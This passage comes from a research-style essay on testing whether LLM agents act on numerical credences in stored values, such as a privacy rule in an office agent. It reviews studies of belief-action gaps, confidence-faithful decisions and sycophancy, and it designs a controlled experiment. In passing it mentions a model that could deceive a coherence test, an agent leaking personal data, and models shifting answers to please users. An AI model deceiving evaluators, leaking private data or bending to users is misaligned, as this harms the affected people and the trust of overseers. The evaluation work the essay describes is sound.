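$$\sum_a q_a(p)\, d_a \le \sum_a q_a(p')\, d_a$$

Yamin and colleagues search for any set of $d_a$ that satisfies this. They prove that if both conditions hold, some near-rational agent with the reported beliefs would produce the same data. That doesn't prove the model has those beliefs, and a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could pass the test.

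They tested Llama 4 Scout, DeepSeek R1 and two reasoning settings of GPT-5 on four medical tasks, with 200 cases in each. The model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the completeness condition, but many of the failures were small. Knowing the model's decision as well as its reported probability reduced the error in predicting the true diagnosis by about 15% on average for Llama, and by only 5% or 6% for the others. GPT-5 on minimal reasoning failed the statistical test on the diabetes task even though knowing its decision didn't improve the prediction at all.

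The models did better on the other condition. In 9 of the 16 combinations, choices clearly shifted in the right direction as the reported probability rose. The results for six more were compatible with no shift between some levels, and in one, Llama on childhood fever, choices shifted in the wrong direction. Yamin and colleagues also found that a model's probabilities were often inconsistent with each other, even when the model did well on the decision tests. A model can therefore use its probabilities in decisions even when they are incoherent.

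The completeness condition can't be applied directly to the privacy value, because there is no true answer to compare with the decision. The condition about the direction of choices does apply, and it solves a problem with counting actions. If a higher credence leads the office agent to let the contractor read the file at the office, the agent removes details less often but protects privacy more. An experimenter should therefore measure how much privacy the agent's choices protect, and decide in advance how much each action counts.

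### Wrong belief, wrong preference or failure to act

If the office agent sends the addresses, it may not have noticed them, it may care little about privacy, or it may have noticed and cared but failed to act accordingly. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes in a small artificial world.

Their agent used gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. It had to cross a 9-by-9 grid, collect a key, go through a locked door and reach a goal. At every step it saw the whole map and chose to move left, right, up or down. The researchers recorded 200 trajectories, with 3,194 steps in total.

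To estimate the agent's beliefs, they trained probes to read its position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open from the model's activations. To estimate its preferences, they worked backwards from its moves. They looked for a value $g$ for each state that would make the chosen moves likely, on the assumption that the agent tends to move to states it values more. If $T(s,a)$ is the state that follows from action $a$ in state $s$, the belief-action gap for a chosen action $a$ is

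$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}\big[g(T(s,a'))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[g(T(s,a))\big]$$

where the averages are over the states in which the agent may believe itself to be. For example, if moving right has an expected value of 2.0 on the agent's estimated beliefs and preferences, but it moves up, which has a value of 1.5, the gap is 0.5.

The probes identified the key and the door in new states with 100% accuracy before the agent reasoned and about 89% afterwards. They identified the agent's exact position 35% of the time before reasoning and 13% afterwards, compared with under 3% for guessing. The estimated preferences predicted 29.2% of the agent's moves before reasoning and 45.2% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves.

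Reasoning reduced the average gap from 0.467 to 0.268, although the probes' estimates of the agent's position became vaguer. Okcu and colleagues conclude that the better agreement between belief and action didn't come from more precise beliefs about the world. This conclusion should be treated with caution because the preferences predicted 29.2% of moves, barely better than guessing, and the researchers fitted separate values before and after reasoning.

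Three cases give more direct evidence of the failure to act. In each, the agent walked into a wall, but when asked about the same map in a separate query, the model correctly answered that the way was blocked. Three cases are too few to show how often this happens, and a direct question may bring out information that the model never used when it chose its move.

The researchers also added a sentence to the agent's reasoning asserting that its second choice was correct. The agent always switched to that move if the probability of the move it would eventually have made was below 70%, and still switched 62.5% of the time when that probability was at least 95%. A neutral sentence changed the choice in under 10% of cases. Pushing the activations towards a chosen move worked only 3.6% of the time, no more often than pushing them in a random direction. A probe had been able to predict from the activations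 how decided the agent was, so being able to read information from activations doesn't necessarily mean one can use it to control the action.

This result is encouraging for value nodes, which influence the model through text. But a sentence that names the correct move is close to an instruction, and a general value has to guide the model without naming the move. The result also means that a remark in the manager's message could easily hide the effect of a credence, so the experimenter has to keep the message fixed.

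### A proposed credence sweep

An experimenter could test the office agent by setting its privacy node to 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and running the agent many times at each level. The speed node stays at 0.9, and the model, tools, files and manager's messages stay the same. Each run starts from a fresh copy of the private state. A program then checks whether any personal details reached the contractor, and a run counts as careful if none did. The experimenter also records which action the agent took, because in a careful run it could have removed the details, asked the manager or done nothing.

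The prompt should explain once that each number shows how strongly the agent accepts a statement. It should not tell the agent to act on its values. It also should not describe how an agent at 0.9 behaves, although the prompts of Bilgin and colleagues gave such descriptions for their strength scores. The addresses should be easy to see, so that a failure to notice them isn't mistaken for a weak value.

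The experimenter should first run trials without the privacy node. If the agent is careful in 98% of them, a higher credence can barely raise that rate, so they should make the request more urgent until the rate falls closer to 50%. The urgency should then stay fixed while the credence varies. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang et al.) found that the values models expressed didn't rise or fall steadily as pressures such as economic hardship grew, so changing urgency and credence together would make the results hard to interpret.

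To tell a 50% rate of careful action from a 60% rate, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm, the usual approximation for the number of runs in each condition is

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.4)}{(0.6 - 0.5)^2} \approx 384$$

A slightly more exact formula gives 388, so the experiment needs about 390 runs per condition. Detecting a difference between 50% and 70% would take fewer than 100. The experimenter should also choose the main comparison, such as 0.1 against 0.9, in advance, because five levels allow ten pairwise comparisons and one of them may look significant by chance.

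If all 390 runs used the customer file, they would show only how the agent treats that file. A better design would use perhaps 39 situations with ten runs each, including files that the designer never had in mind, and would repeat every situation at every credence. Runs in the same situation tend to resemble each other, so the analysis should compare credences within each situation. The test should also use several wordings of the value, each appearing equally often at every credence.

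Wilder asks whether the holder of a belief is the model, the model with a particular prompt, or the model with a whole conversation. For a value node, it makes sense to test the complete agent, including its harness. A company that changes the model or the harness would therefore have to run the sweep again.

### Controls

An agent might act more carefully at a credence of 0.9 than at 0.1 without having accepted the value. It might be responding to any mention of privacy, or to any large number. Five controls would help rule out these explanations.

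| Control | What the agent's private state contains | What the control can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Node deleted | No privacy node | How careful the agent is without the value |
| Statement negated | "Users' private data needs no protection" | Whether the agent responds to the content or just to the topic |
| Number without statement | A node with a credence but no sentence | Whether a high number alone makes the agent careful |
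| Unrelated node | "Use metric units" in place of the privacy value | Whether any value node has the same effect |
| Credence in words | "You are almost certain that users' private data should be protected" | Whether the agent understands degrees of acceptance but ignores decimals |

Each of the last four controls must be run at both a high and a low credence. With the five main levels and the deleted node, that makes 14 conditions, or 5,460 runs.

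The negated statement is the most demanding control. At a credence of 0.9, it should make the agent about as careless as the original statement does at 0.1. If the agent is instead more careful than it is with no node, it may be responding to the word "private" rather than to the statement's meaning. The unrelated node checks for the kind of effect Jeong and colleagues found, where a belief about online privacy reduced searches about smoking.

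When the credence is put into words, the phrases must describe acceptance, not conduct. Some of Akbar and colleagues' phrases mention being "committed" to a policy, which might push an agent to act more than a number would. If the phrases affect the agent's behaviour and the decimals don't, a designer could store the number and have the program translate it into a phrase.

### Published studies that come close

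The nearest published design is in *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (2026), which put numerical traits, such as "Altruism: 2 out of 5" and "Risk Aversion: 4 out of 5", into the prompts of models playing economic games. Its controls were irrelevant traits, such as a preference for the colour orange, and a prompt that described only a helpful assistant. These resemble the unrelated and deleted nodes. But a level of altruism describes how altruistic the player is, which is closer to a value's importance than to a credence in it.

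*Interpolative Decoding* (2025) varied the strength of personality traits more gradually and measured how models divided $100 with a coworker. It set the strength by moving between a low-trait and a high-trait prompt during text generation, so the model never had to interpret a number. It also changed the order of the sentences in the prompts, a precaution that should be included in the sweep. Neither study varied how sure an agent was of a moral value and then checked what the agent did in an office task or a similar one.

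### Flat lines, steps, slopes and reversals

Plotting the rate of careful action against the credence could give several shapes, and each needs the controls to interpret it.

A flat line at the same height as the rate with the node deleted would suggest that the value has no effect, while one well above it would suggest that the stored sentence matters but its credence doesn't. If the line is near 0% or 100%, the situations were too easy or too hard to reveal much. With 390 runs per level, two identical rates would still be compatible with a true difference of up to about 7 percentage points either way.

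Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found a flat line in a related test. Models could answer a difficult question or abstain. A correct answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned 0, and a wrong answer cost a penalty $\lambda$, which the prompt stated and the researchers raised to as much as 100. To maximize its expected score, a model should answer only if its confidence is at least

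$$\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With a penalty of 10 for a wrong answer, the rule is to answer only when confidence is at least 91%. The ten models Wang and colleagues tested still answered almost every question. On one set of very hard questions, GPT-5 mini reported an average confidence of 67%, but its decisions matched the rule only 26% of the time when the penalty was 10 or more. Telling models to use their confidence when deciding made hardly any difference. When the researchers applied the rule to the models' stated confidence, all ten models' scores improved.

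The result shows that a model can report a sensible number and be given the stakes without either affecting its decision. This may not hold for newer models, since GPT-5.6 Terra's decisions came close to following the instructed thresholds in Smolin and Wilder's test, though those decisions concerned outside events rather than the correctness of the model's own answers.

A step would mean that the agent changes its choice at a particular credence. An agent that weighs credence by stakes should do this for a single file, so a step doesn't show that the agent handles credences crudely. Smolin and Wilder found that weaker models' choices rose only slightly and noisily with their inferred beliefs, while stronger models came closer to a sharp threshold.

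One can find out what causes a step by stating the stakes in the prompt and then changing them. Halving the stakes for privacy from 10 to 5 should move the step from 0.36 to 0.72. If the step stays near 0.5, the agent is probably treating the credence as a yes or no. Locating the step would require testing more credence levels, because the original five are 0.2 apart.

A slope, in which careful action rises steadily, can come from averaging over different kinds of file, even though it best fits the intuition that an agent acts on a value more as its credence in that value rises. Suppose an agent starts protecting medical records at a credence of 0.2, home addresses at 0.4, phone numbers at 0.6 and work email addresses at 0.8. Each kind of file shows a sharp step, but the rate of careful action across all four kinds rises from 0% to 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% over the five credence levels. Only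 repeated runs on one file can show whether the agent gradually becomes more likely to act carefully in a given situation.

A slope also would not show how the agent interprets the number. A model that treats 0.9 as "very important" could produce the same line as one that treats it as "very probably right". The experimenter could separate these interpretations by storing importance as a second number and varying it independently.

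If the agent takes careful action less often as the credence rises, that would count against the value governing its behaviour, unless the agent had switched to a more protective action. The drop could also be due to chance, so the experimenter should repeat the test at the credence levels on either side of it.

Real reversals are plausible, because models don't always respond more to higher stated confidence. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) measured how far a user's opinion shifts models' answers to moral questions. Of nine models that the opinion affected, four (three after a correction for multiple comparisons) did not shift more as the user's stated confidence rose. GPT-5 mini shifted most at a middle level of confidence, Claude Haiku 4.5 shifted less at each higher level, and only Claude Sonnet 5 clearly shifted more at each higher level. Rephrasing one hedged objection also changed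 its effect on Sonnet 5 by 20 percentage points. The confidence in that study was the user's, not the agent's, but an office agent could plausibly treat a credence of "0.9" as pressure, or "0.5" as a reason to stop and ask the manager.
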